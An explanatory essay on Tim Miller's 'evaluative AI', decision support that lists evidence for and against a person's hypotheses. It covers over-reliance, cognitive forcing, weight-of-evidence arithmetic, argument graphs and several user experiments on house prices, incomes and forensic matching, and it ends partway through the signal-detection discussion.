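# When AI that weighs evidence instead of recommending suits a decision: stakes, accountability, frequency and time

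## Decision support that gives evidence instead of an answer

A decision support tool helps a person make a decision without making it for them. Many such tools now use artificial intelligence, and they are usually recommendation-driven, which means the software takes in the facts of a case, shows the answer its model rates best, and often adds an explanation. Evaluative AI instead shows evidence for and against the options a person is considering and leaves the judgment to them. Tim Miller (2023) proposed the idea in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He also calls it hypothesis-driven support, because the person's own hypothesis determines which evidence the software shows.

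Miller's worked example is the diagnosis of a skin lesion. A doctor is looking at a mark on a patient's back that itches, sometimes bleeds, and has recently changed colour. The doctor has seven diagnoses to choose from, ranging from a harmless mole to melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

A recommendation-driven tool would display "basal cell carcinoma", another skin cancer, and list the features that favour this diagnosis: the lesion's position, its colour, some scarring and the bleeding. If the doctor asks why the answer is not melanoma, a well-built tool can also list the evidence against melanoma. Both lists support the tool's answer. The lesion's asymmetric shape, the itch and the change of colour are evidence against basal cell carcinoma, but a tool built to justify its answer will typically leave them out. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this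 pattern "recommend and defend".

In Miller's sketch of the alternative, the software puts three of the seven diagnoses in bold as likely but doesn't choose between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees one column of evidence for it (position, colour, scarring and bleeding) and another of evidence against it (shape, itch and colour change). She can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that diagnosis. She makes the final diagnosis and can draw on information the software doesn't have. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a later, working version, a web application built on a skin cancer dataset, where users see positive and negative evidence for different diagnoses.

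Miller illustrates the contrast with two imaginary friends, both with a record of excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are proposing, lays out the evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives you an answer. When the audience at one of Miller's talks had to choose between them, three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster. The result is weak evidence because nobody in the audience had to do the extra work that Prudence's approach requires.

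The two kinds of support overlap more than the parable suggests. Miller writes that evaluative AI does not "(necessarily)" provide recommendations, and he allows for a tool that intervenes after the person has chosen if its own assessment differs by more than some threshold. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recasts the task as ranking hypotheses by the evidence for and against each, and treats the ranking as the system's "preferences", not as a final decision. But to a doctor in a hurry, a ranked list with a clear leader looks much like a recommendation, and Miller had warned in 2023 that even showing a probability for each option might fix people's attention on the most likely one.

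### Following the machine and ignoring it

Miller's case against Bluster starts with how people respond to recommendations. Research found that people often either ignored recommendations because they did not trust them or followed them blindly. The designers of early decision support had assumed that people would consider a recommendation and follow it if it was sound.

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong. Experimenters measure it as the share of the AI's wrong predictions that people match. Under-reliance is departing from the AI when it is right, measured as the share of correct predictions that people do not match. Both terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause. A common explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to take an output as correct because a machine produced it. The common explanation for under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency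 to reject from a machine what one would have accepted from a human. Miller thinks that fixation often underlies both kinds of poor decision: the person searches for evidence to support one hypothesis and never seriously considers another.

Over-reliance and under-reliance need separate measures because a remedy for one can easily worsen the other. A doctor who never looks at the screen avoids over-reliance completely, but she also misses any useful evidence it shows.

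Explanations can help with both only if people read them and think about them. They were supposed to show a doctor why the tool arrived at its answer, so that she could accept the sound answers and reject the faulty ones. Miller reports that his own group watched expert board gamers use an AI assistant and found that many did not truly engage with its recommendations, or with the explanations when the researchers added them. Some players changed how they played, but not enough for a statistically significant improvement. He also grants that a few studies, including one he co-wrote, found benefits from explanation.

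Later work gives a plausible account of when explanations help. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. That condition seems hard for a diagnostic tool to meet, because the doctor may have to re-examine the lesion to check the explanation, which takes about as much effort as making the diagnosis herself.

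A different remedy is cognitive forcing, which is design that makes people think before they see the AI's answer, for instance by delaying it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it took the form of checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

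The best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, commit to their own answer first, or wait thirty seconds. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those given a forcing design.

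That is a real reduction, but people still followed wrong advice about half the time. Even with forcing, wrong advice was worse than no advice. Participants given wrong advice found the right ingredient in 27% of cases with the forcing designs and 8% with plain explanations, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Across all the meals, performance did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and plain explanations, though both beat working without AI. Participants also tended to like and trust a design less the better it protected them from wrong advice.

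Cognitive forcing is still listed as a standard interface remedy, for example in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), but results since 2021 are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

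Miller objects to forcing for a more basic reason than its mixed results. In his terms, it is still Bluster, with a pause before the opinion. After the thirty seconds, the doctor still gets one diagnosis and the reasons for it. If she had been considering melanoma, she gets no help in assessing that.

### How experts reach a judgement

Decision support could fit the way people already think instead of slowing them down. Miller bases his proposal for doing this on two accounts of reasoning, one philosophical and one psychological.

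The philosophical account is Charles Sanders Peirce's idea of abductive reasoning, which means forming and judging hypotheses to explain an observation. Logicians often reduce it to a single inference, that a hypothesis is probably true if it explains the facts better than any other. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, argue that Peirce meant an exploration that takes time and depends heavily on what the reasoner already knows. They and Miller both divide it into five steps, which the skin lesion can illustrate.

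1. The doctor observes something surprising. A mark that the patient has had for years has started to bleed. Whether this counts as surprising depends on her knowledge.
2. She generates hypotheses, which at this point are informed guesses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, perhaps something benign that the patient has scratched.
3. She judges how plausible they are by looking for evidence that supports or undermines each. She may put probabilities on them, but need not. The search can rule some out and suggest new ones.
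4. She settles on the hypothesis that best fits the observation and her past experience. The resolution may be tentative.
5. She extends or revises it when new evidence arrives, such as a laboratory report.

The psychological account is the Data/Frame theory, which Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* page dates to 2006 and credits to Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. It came from studying experts at work. A frame is a person's working model of what is going on, and is looser than a hypothesis. Data are the observations the person connects with that frame. Klein describes making sense of a situation as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". For example, a doctor who suspects melanoma will ask when the colour changed. If she had started from another frame, she might not have asked, and the answer would never have become part of her data.

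Hoffman and colleagues find the two accounts largely consistent, with one difference. Peirce's steps run more or less in a line, whereas in the Data/Frame theory the process is a closed loop, because the frame determines what counts as further data. The loop makes fixation easier to understand, since someone with a poor frame looks in the wrong places and finds little evidence against it.

Miller first concludes from this that researchers on cognitive forcing undervalue intuition. Much of their work treats fast, intuitive thinking as a source of bias that good design should interrupt. According to Klein, experts use intuition to produce a short list of likely options and then test them, so a design that suppresses intuition wastes their expertise. Miller cites a 2003 study of gastroenterology in which intuitive diagnosis significantly outperformed step-by-step testing of hypotheses. He adds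 that the experiments in which people ignored explanations mostly used members of the public with little at stake, and that experts facing serious consequences may behave differently.

His second lesson is that a recommendation gives the doctor something else to explain. She wanted to explain a bleeding lesion, and now she must also work out why the software suggested basal cell carcinoma and whether its reasoning is sound. Conventional explanations help her understand the software, whereas evaluative AI is meant to help her understand the patient's condition by supplying evidence for the third step, where she judges her hypotheses.

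His most interesting evidence is a 2003 doctoral thesis by J. W. Rudolph on trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it.

This supports Miller's proposal to show people the evidence against what they currently believe, which recommendation-driven tools typically fail to do, more strongly than it supports withholding the answer. A tool could name a diagnosis and then list everything that counts against it, and a doctor could use that list just as the best trainees used their own doubts. Miller would presumably reply that people fixate on an answer once a machine has given it to them, but a study of trainees testing their own ideas cannot settle how people respond to machines.

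### The conditions

Near the end of his introduction, Miller calls evaluative AI "more suitable" for some decisions than for others. He names "medium- and high-stakes decisions" for which a human is "ultimately accountable", and adds "low frequency decision making" in which the person "has time to explore options".

Miller does not define any of the four conditions. Stakes are how much is lost if the decision is wrong, who loses it and how hard the loss is to reverse. An accountable decision maker is a person who has the authority to decide, must give reasons for the decision and bears consequences for it. Decision frequency is how often one person faces the same kind of decision. Time to explore is how long that person has to examine more than one option before a decision is due. Decision frequency and time to explore can vary independently. A judge may hear similar cases every week and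 have days for each, while a pilot may meet a particular emergency once in a career and have seconds to decide.

The wording leaves it unclear whether a decision has to meet all four conditions, but requiring all four fits the rest of the paper better. The sentence could also describe two separate kinds of decision, serious ones for which someone is accountable and rare, unhurried ones. Evaluative AI would then suit a rare, unhurried choice about something trivial, whereas Miller concludes that Bluster can be useful "in low stakes decisions or if time is limited". The "or" suggests that either low stakes or limited time can be enough to favour a recommendation. Even so, Miller only calls evaluative AI "more suitable" under the four conditions, and nowhere claims that it fails as soon as one of them isn't met.

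He adds a third case to low stakes and limited time in which recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions, "making decisions at scale". He gives no example, but a bank that screens many thousands of loan applications seems to be one. Scale is similar to high frequency but not the same, since an organisation can spread a huge number of decisions over so many people that each faces few.

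Readers have to piece together the reasons for the list from other parts of the paper. The clearest is that weighing evidence takes effort. Miller finds it "difficult to imagine" that evaluative AI will lower the mental effort of deciding, since a recommendation is convenient largely because it reduces what a person must consider. The extra effort is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious, and it is possible only when there is time. The condition about accountability fits his concern with control, since the person who answers for a decision has a claim to choose which options to examine. He offers no separate argument for low frequency, though the effort adds up each time a decision is repeated.

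The time condition is also less clear-cut than Miller's conclusion implies. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that a tool that filters out unlikely options could speed up time-sensitive decisions. His own example, melanoma diagnosis, meets only some of his conditions. A missed melanoma is a high-stakes error for which the doctor is accountable, but a dermatologist in a busy clinic judges skin lesions often and has little time for each. A family doctor who occasionally sees a worrying lesion fits his conditions better.

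*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) calls itself a position paper, and it states these conditions without testing them. Miller ran no experiment comparing evaluative AI with recommendations, so the paper doesn't show at what stakes or time limits the better choice changes. Most of his evidence concerns the failings of recommendations, which doesn't establish that giving people evidence would work better. People who skim past explanations may skim past evidence too. Miller himself calls this "a very real risk", but he argues that people will engage more with a tool that leaves them in control and follows a process they would naturally follow. He also predicts that participants in experiments will opt for less work and get worse results.

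The list also omits whether the AI is a better judge than the person it is helping. This matters because recommendations make the most sense when the AI is more accurate than the person.

Researchers have since begun to test the format, starting with *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) and *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024). In August 2026, Yin and colleagues wrote that only "a handful of approaches" existed for putting evaluative AI into practice and that this work was in its early stages.

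## How a tool produces evidence for and against an option

In Miller's sketch, bleeding counts for basal cell carcinoma and itching counts against it. A working tool needs a rule for deciding whether each finding counts for or against an option. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) build evaluative AI using weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) had already used it to explain the output of machine learning models in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, which traces the idea to Peirce and its modern form to the statistician I. J. Good.

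### Weight of evidence

For a hypothesis h and a finding x, the weight is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the finding if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. When the finding is more probable under the hypothesis, its weight is positive and it goes in the "for" column. When it is less probable, its weight is negative and it goes in the "against" column. A weight of zero means the finding doesn't help either way. If other lesions were dark as often as melanomas, darkness would have zero weight, even if nearly every melanoma were dark.

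Because the weights are logarithms, a tool can add them up over several findings. Bayes' rule then gives

log odds after the evidence = prior log odds + total weight of evidence

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the findings. In medicine, they mostly reflect how common a condition is.

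Suppose a diagnosis has a prior probability of 0.2, so its prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. One finding is 6 times as likely if the diagnosis is true as if it is false, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. Another finding is half as likely if the diagnosis is true, so its weight is −0.69. The weights add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3, so the odds triple to 0.75. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.43. The evidence as a whole favours the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still more likely to be false than true.

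Few doctors would want to read logarithms, so the tool can translate each weight into words. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give these rules of thumb in the tutorial for their software:

| Grade | How many times as likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | up to 3 times | below 1.15 |
| Substantial | between 3 and 10 times | from 1.15 up to 2.3 |
| Strong | between 10 and 100 times | from 2.3 up to 4.61 |
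| Decisive | more than 100 times | over 4.61 |

The same cut-offs with a minus sign grade the evidence against a hypothesis. This gives seven grades: three for, three against and "not significant" in the middle. In the example, the first finding is substantial evidence for the diagnosis and the second is not significant.

The grades can be misleading because they leave out the prior. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a finding is 100 times as likely in patients who have it. The finding is at the threshold for "decisive", but a patient with it has only about a 9% chance of having the disease.

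Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore display the prior odds next to the weights. They argue that log odds are a natural unit for human thinking, but their user study gives some reason to doubt this. Seven of the ten machine learning practitioners in the study struggled with prior probabilities, although the group spent about a third of its tutorial time on them. Most ended up ignoring the priors or using them incorrectly. They did manage the later questions for which priors mattered, possibly by reading the probabilities on the screen. Two participants also gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. The sample is small, but I see no reason to expect doctors to find priors easier than machine learning practitioners do.

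### Counting a finding twice

Weights can be added only if each one takes into account the findings already counted. Suppose the first finding was the patient's report that the mark bleeds, and the doctor then notices a spot of blood on the patient's shirt where the mark touches it. Given the report, the spot is about equally likely whether or not the diagnosis is true, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the correct extra weight is close to zero.

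Software that treats the two findings as independent will multiply the odds by 6 again for the spot of blood. This raises the odds from 0.75 to 4.5 and the probability from 0.43 to 0.82. The diagnosis now looks very likely, though the doctor has learned nothing new.

Le and colleagues take this risk in their tool, which estimates the probabilities with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that assumes features are independent within each class. They applied it to house prices, with features that include construction quality and kitchen quality. Well-built houses presumably tend to have good kitchens, so the tool may count some of the same evidence twice. Their method would also work with models that don't assume independence, but those need an estimate of how likely each finding is given all the earlier ones. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are difficult to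 make for complex data such as images.

A person can correct some of these errors. Le and colleagues multiply each weight by a factor, γ, for how much the finding matters in the expert's view:

woe(h) = γ₁ × woe(h | x₁) + γ₂ × woe(h | x₂) + …

Their example is dense hair in a photograph of a lesion. The model may give the hair a high weight, but a clinician who knows it is irrelevant ignores it, which amounts to setting γ to 0. If the doctor in the worked example sets γ to 0 for the spot of blood, the probability returns to 0.43. But γ describes a judgement she makes in her head, and she can only discount a finding that she recognises as irrelevant or repeated.

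How easily a doctor can weigh a tool's evidence depends on how the tool describes it. One version of the skin cancer application in *Visual Evaluative AI* finds visual patterns by itself and labels them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". It marks each pattern on the image and shows five training images with the same pattern. Another version uses twelve named concepts, such as "regular pigmentation", which it learned from a separate set of labelled images. A doctor can judge whether regular pigmentation matters for this patient, but she has to work out what Feature 3 is before she can judge whether it matters. Both versions classified lesions about as accurately as the original image models, so producing evidence need not make a model less accurate. The tool's developers had not yet evaluated it with clinicians.

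### Argument graphs

Weight of evidence links each finding directly to a hypothesis. Yin and colleagues prefer argument graphs, which can represent longer chains of reasoning. Each node is an argument, such as a symptom, a diagnosis or a treatment, and each arrow shows that one argument supports or attacks another. Every node starts with a weight between 0 and 1 for its plausibility or importance, and every arrow has a weight for the strength of its influence. A formula then calculates each node's final strength from its starting weight and the strengths of the arguments that support or attack it.

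The illustration has three layers. Symptoms such as fever and cough support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia and asthma, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. A diagnosis is therefore both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence about the treatment. When every symptom, diagnosis and treatment starts at a strength of 0.5 and every support or attack has full weight, antivirals and antibiotics both finish at 0.40 and bronchodilators, which open the airways, at 0.31. These strengths rank the treatments but aren't probabilities, so 0.40 does not mean that antivirals would be right for 40% of such patients.

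A doctor can challenge any part of the graph, which is its main attraction. If she thinks the cough matters less than the tool assumes, she can lower its weight and see whether the ranking changes. Several formulas also guarantee some sensible behaviour. For instance, more supporting evidence never lowers an option's rank, and two options with identical evidence rank equally.

Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether these formulas keep a ranking stable when the weights change slightly. This is a serious gap because whoever chooses the weights will rarely know them precisely. The proposal also assumes that the initial graph is correct, and users who edit it can add misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose. None of the proposed principles deals with overlapping evidence. If someone enters the bleeding and the spot of blood as separate supporting arguments, a graph can double-count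 them, just as a sum of weights can.

### Whether a ranking is a recommendation

A ranking with one option at the top makes decision support recommendation-driven, because it presents that option as the best one. Miller counts ranked lists among the forms a recommendation can take. Yin and colleagues stress that a ranking is not a final decision, but neither is a recommendation, since a doctor who sees "basal cell carcinoma" on the screen can reject it. The tie in the treatment example is an exception because it puts no single option first, so the doctor still has to choose between antivirals and antibiotics.

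A tool that shows only weights of evidence can still reveal the model's prediction. Le and colleagues point out that when all the options have the same prior probability, the model predicts the option with the largest total weight. Users can then work out the prediction by adding up the weights for each option, and looking for the longest bars may be enough.

The difference is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much work a person must do to find the preferred answer and what else she sees along the way. The bold type in Miller's sketch is further from a recommendation, because the tool can bold every diagnosis whose probability is close enough to that of the most likely one, and can hide the probabilities.

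### Language models as writers of pros and cons

Weight of evidence requires data on how often each finding occurs, and an argument graph requires someone to build it. A language model can take a patient's notes and a proposed diagnosis and write points for and against the diagnosis in ordinary sentences. Yin and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Andrea Ermellino and colleagues that produces pros and cons in this conversational style.

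With weight of evidence, two probabilities determine whether a finding counts for or against an option and by how much, and a critic can check both probabilities. A language model isn't bound by such a rule. It can write a plausible case for either side of many questions and may invent a supporting fact. Yin and colleagues hope to reduce that risk by putting the model's arguments into a graph where people can challenge each one, but they call the reliable extraction of arguments "a core bottleneck".

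Another safeguard is to let people read the sources. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a study of AI-supported fact-checking in which participants could open the documents behind the AI's verdicts. About two-thirds opened every document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. With the documents available, participants evaluated the AI's output successfully whatever kind of explanation came with it, and they became more critical when an explanation didn't match its source. According to the paper, people may have opened so many documents partly because they were embedded in the screen where they did the task.

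A medical tool could copy this by showing the relevant line of the patient's record beside each point. Doing so would probably help less than it does in fact-checking, where a document may settle whether a claim is true. A line in a record can confirm that the lesion bled, but the doctor still has to judge how strongly bleeding points to melanoma.

### How evidence misleads

Evidence can also mislead when none of it is made up. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, members of the public judged whether the price of each house was low, medium or high. One house had only positive evidence for "medium" and strong negative evidence for "high". All the participants chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence".

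The two columns can't independently check each other because they come from the same model. If the model is wrong about a house, its error can appear both as evidence for the wrong price and as evidence against the right one. The problem is worse when the tool can't access the inner workings of the model it explains. For such models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the weights from the model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. A large weight then shows that a finding strongly affects the model's prediction, which may or may not mean that it is relevant to the patient's actual outcome.

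Leaving out true findings can also mislead. No doctor can read thousands of weights, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest displaying only the largest, and mention a cut-off of 2 as Good's rule of thumb. That cut-off would hide both findings in the worked example, though together they triple the odds. Five independent findings, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, would together multiply the odds by 32, yet each alone would be graded "not significant". A tool that hides small weights should at least show their total.

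Fluent text adds the risk that people will respond to the amount of evidence more than to its quality. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this kind of persuasion in text chats about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

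The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

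The effect extended to behaviour as well as stated opinions. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

These results don't transfer directly to a tool that lists pros and cons. The AI was instructed to persuade, and argued one side to people who had little to lose by changing their minds. A doctor also knows more about skin than most participants knew about policy, although knowledge made only a modest difference, with the AI's advantage over humans at 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

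The finding about volume is harder to dismiss. If a language model writes nine claims supporting one diagnosis and three supporting another, a doctor may choose the first whether or not the claims for it are true. Designers could limit the number and length of the claims for each option, but this would only reduce the risk, since even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, but a doctor usually has to make a diagnosis long before then.

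### The option nobody examines

Miller wants the person to control which hypotheses the tool examines, which is risky even when all the evidence is accurate. Suppose a certain kind of skin mark has a prior probability of 0.6 of being a harmless mole, 0.2 of being basal cell carcinoma and 0.2 of being melanoma. A finding appears in 10% of the moles, 60% of the carcinomas and 90% of the melanomas.

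A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma selects that diagnosis in the tool. The finding appears in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 30% of all other marks, so the tool correctly lists it as evidence for her diagnosis. The finding raises the probability of basal cell carcinoma from 0.2 to 0.33. But it also raises the probability of melanoma from 0.2 to 0.5, and she will not see that unless she selects melanoma too.

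Looking for evidence against her own idea, as the best trainee anaesthetists did, would not have helped her here, because the finding does support basal cell carcinoma over "not h", which combines melanoma with a much larger number of harmless moles. Weight of evidence can also compare two named diagnoses directly. Comparing basal cell carcinoma with melanoma would favour melanoma, but someone first has to think of making that comparison.

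One solution is to show the evidence for every option at once. Le and colleagues did this with their three house prices, so their experiment could not measure how often people leave the right option unopened. Seven diagnoses might fit on a screen, but hundreds would not. Miller would also let the tool filter out unlikely options and suggest ones the person has not considered. This gives the tool some of the control he wanted the person to keep, and a doctor may never look at a diagnosis that the filter wrongly removed.

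Neither remedy helps if the right answer is missing from the list. In a tool with seven diagnoses, evidence against one is only evidence for the other six. If the patient has a condition not on the list, the weights can show which of the seven it most resembles, but not that all seven are wrong.

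## What experiments found when evidence replaced recommendations

Three controlled experiments published between 2024 and 2026 compared people who saw evidence with people who saw a recommendation. In the earliest, people who saw evidence made slightly better judgements. The other two found no gain in accuracy, though the latest found that recommendations made people more willing to say yes. All three recruited members of the public, who priced houses, estimated incomes or solved word puzzles.

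### House prices

Le and colleagues recruited 302 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged whether twelve houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and build quality.

The recommendation group also saw the price band the model predicted and the weights of evidence for that prediction. The explanation-only group saw the same weights but not the prediction, so they had to work out which price band the weights referred to. The evidence group saw the weights for all three price bands but no prediction.

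The researchers chose houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six, and it was very confident about three of the wrong ones. Participants did not know this. Anyone who always followed the model would have got six answers right, too few for the £2 bonus, which required nine.

Participants divided 100 points of likelihood among the three prices for each house. The researchers calculated a Brier score from the likelihood each person gave to the price they chose. Someone who put 80% on "medium" scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for that house if the answer was right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average over all twelve houses, and lower is better.

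| Average result | Recommendation | Explanation only | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evidence group's Brier score was significantly better than those of the other two groups, but the improvement over recommendations was small, at about a third of the typical spread between participants. Evidence somewhat reduced how much misplaced confidence hurt people's scores. Still, none of the groups judged the houses well. Someone who put 50% on their chosen price every time would have scored 0.25, right or wrong, which is better than all three averages.

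For the six houses the model got wrong, participants' answers matched the model's on an average of 3.2 houses in the evidence group and 4.4 in the recommendation group. For the six it got right, their answers differed from the model's on an average of 1.5 houses in the evidence group and 1.1 in the recommendation group. Evidence thus helped people avoid about 1.2 more of the model's errors, but they also missed about 0.4 more of its correct answers. People who avoided an error could still answer wrongly, because they had two other prices to choose from. Evidence would compare less favourably with recommendations if the model were wrong less often.

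Over-reliance was almost the same in the explanation-only group as in the evidence group, so hiding the prediction seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in over-reliance. But people in the explanation-only group, who saw weights for only one unnamed price, also rejected many correct predictions. Showing the evidence for all three prices reduced this under-reliance from 41% to 24%. That reduction is a better argument for Miller's format than the reduction in over-reliance, because a tool can hide its answer without helping people compare the options.

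An earlier experiment had more favorable results for explanations without recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* reports that Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people given only an explanation made better decisions and learned more. Le and colleagues suggest that people in that experiment could more easily see which answer an explanation supported.

People in the evidence group never saw the model's prediction, so "over-reliance" is an awkward term for their mistakes. It means only that a person chose the same wrong price as the model. Some of them may have made the mistake independently, because an unusual house can mislead both a person and a model. The experiment had no group working without AI to show how often this happens, so we can't know whether people with evidence did better than they would have alone.

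To find out how people used the information, the researchers asked another 95 participants to do the same task and explain each choice in writing. They ran this as a separate experiment because having to give reasons makes people think harder, which could have changed the main results. On all but two of the houses, the evidence group used the weights more than the other groups did. People with a recommendation often checked it against the facts about the house. One rejected a prediction because the model seemed not to have accounted for the house's great age. The explanation-only group mostly ignored the weights.

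People in the evidence group also noticed when two prices had similar support. Some then went back to the facts about the house, while others picked the price that looked slightly better supported. Le and colleagues think this awareness of uncertainty helped people be less confident when the model was wrong. It did not help when the evidence clearly favoured the wrong price, as with the expensive house that everyone judged to be medium-priced.

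### Incomes, with fewer decisions and higher pay

Jaroslaw Kornowicz tried to get closer to Miller's conditions. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (*International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*, 2025), participants had twenty facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz asked for only four judgements because Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions, and he paid more for each one to imitate higher stakes. The bonus could reach £6, or £1.50 per judgement, compared with about 17p in the house-price experiment.

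The bonus depended on the Brier score. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25 and receive no bonus, while perfect predictions earned the full £6. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before they started and learned how they had done only after the fourth judgement.

There were five groups. One worked without AI, one saw the model's estimate as a percentage, one saw evidence for and against a high income straight away, and one saw both the estimate and the evidence. In the fifth, the evaluative AI group, each side's evidence was hidden behind a button, and participants chose whether and when to open it. This is closer to Miller's idea that people should control what they examine. Kornowicz added written descriptions of the evidence because people in a pretest had struggled to understand bar charts like those in the house-price experiment.

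Kornowicz predicted that the evaluative AI group would make the best decisions, take the longest and report the most mental effort. Evaluative AI did not significantly improve decisions. He reports that participants using it engaged only superficially with the evidence and thought about the task much as people using conventional AI did. He suspects that all the forms of AI led people to leave some of their thinking to the machine.

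This result counts against Miller's expectation that people would engage more when they had control. But opening the evidence is a weak sign of engagement, since a person can press both buttons and barely read what appears. Kornowicz therefore also asked participants to describe how they had reached their estimates.

However, four judgements give a noisy measure of how well someone decides. If a participant says 90% and is wrong, that answer adds 0.81 to the total, which raises the average by 0.20 over four judgements but only 0.07 over twelve. An increase of 0.20 is nearly nine times the improvement of 0.023 in the house-price experiment, so an experiment with four judgements per person could easily miss a real improvement of that size. Studies of rare decisions generally face this problem, because making an experiment more realistic leaves less data from each person.

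The experiment also had no comparison group with lower pay or more judgements, so it can show how evaluative AI performed under conditions slightly closer to Miller's, but not whether those conditions made a difference. A participant who lost the £6 harmed nobody else and didn't have to justify the estimate to anyone.

### The evidence people require before saying yes

Two people can be equally accurate and still make different errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) illustrates this with two forensic analysts who use AI to look for suspects in thousands of digital files. One sees a recommended match, and the other explores the evidence without a recommendation. They agree in the example case, but over many cases one may accuse more innocent people.

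Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people distinguish true matches from false ones and how readily they say yes. It uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true matches that the person accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of false matches that the person accepts. The two measures are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here d′ (pronounced "d prime") is sensitivity, and a higher value means the person is better at telling true matches from false ones. The evidence threshold is c, and a higher value means the person needs more evidence before saying yes. Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1.

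Suppose the two analysts each examine 100 true matches and 100 false ones. The cautious analyst accepts 50 of the true matches and 16 of the false ones. Her sensitivity is 0 − (−1) = 1, and her threshold is −0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5. The other analyst accepts 84 of the true matches and 50 of the false ones. His sensitivity is also 1 − 0 = 1, but his threshold is −0.5 × (1 + 0) = −0.5. Both are right 134 times out of 200, but he accepts 34 more true matches than she does and 34 more false ones.

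If two analysts make the same number of errors, but one more often accuses innocent people and the other more often misses suspects, an experiment that measured only accuracy would find no difference between them. A measure of over-reliance could miss the difference too, because it counts how often people follow wrong advice regardless of whether the advice was to say yes or no. Which analyst is preferable depends on whether a false accusation or a missed suspect does more harm.

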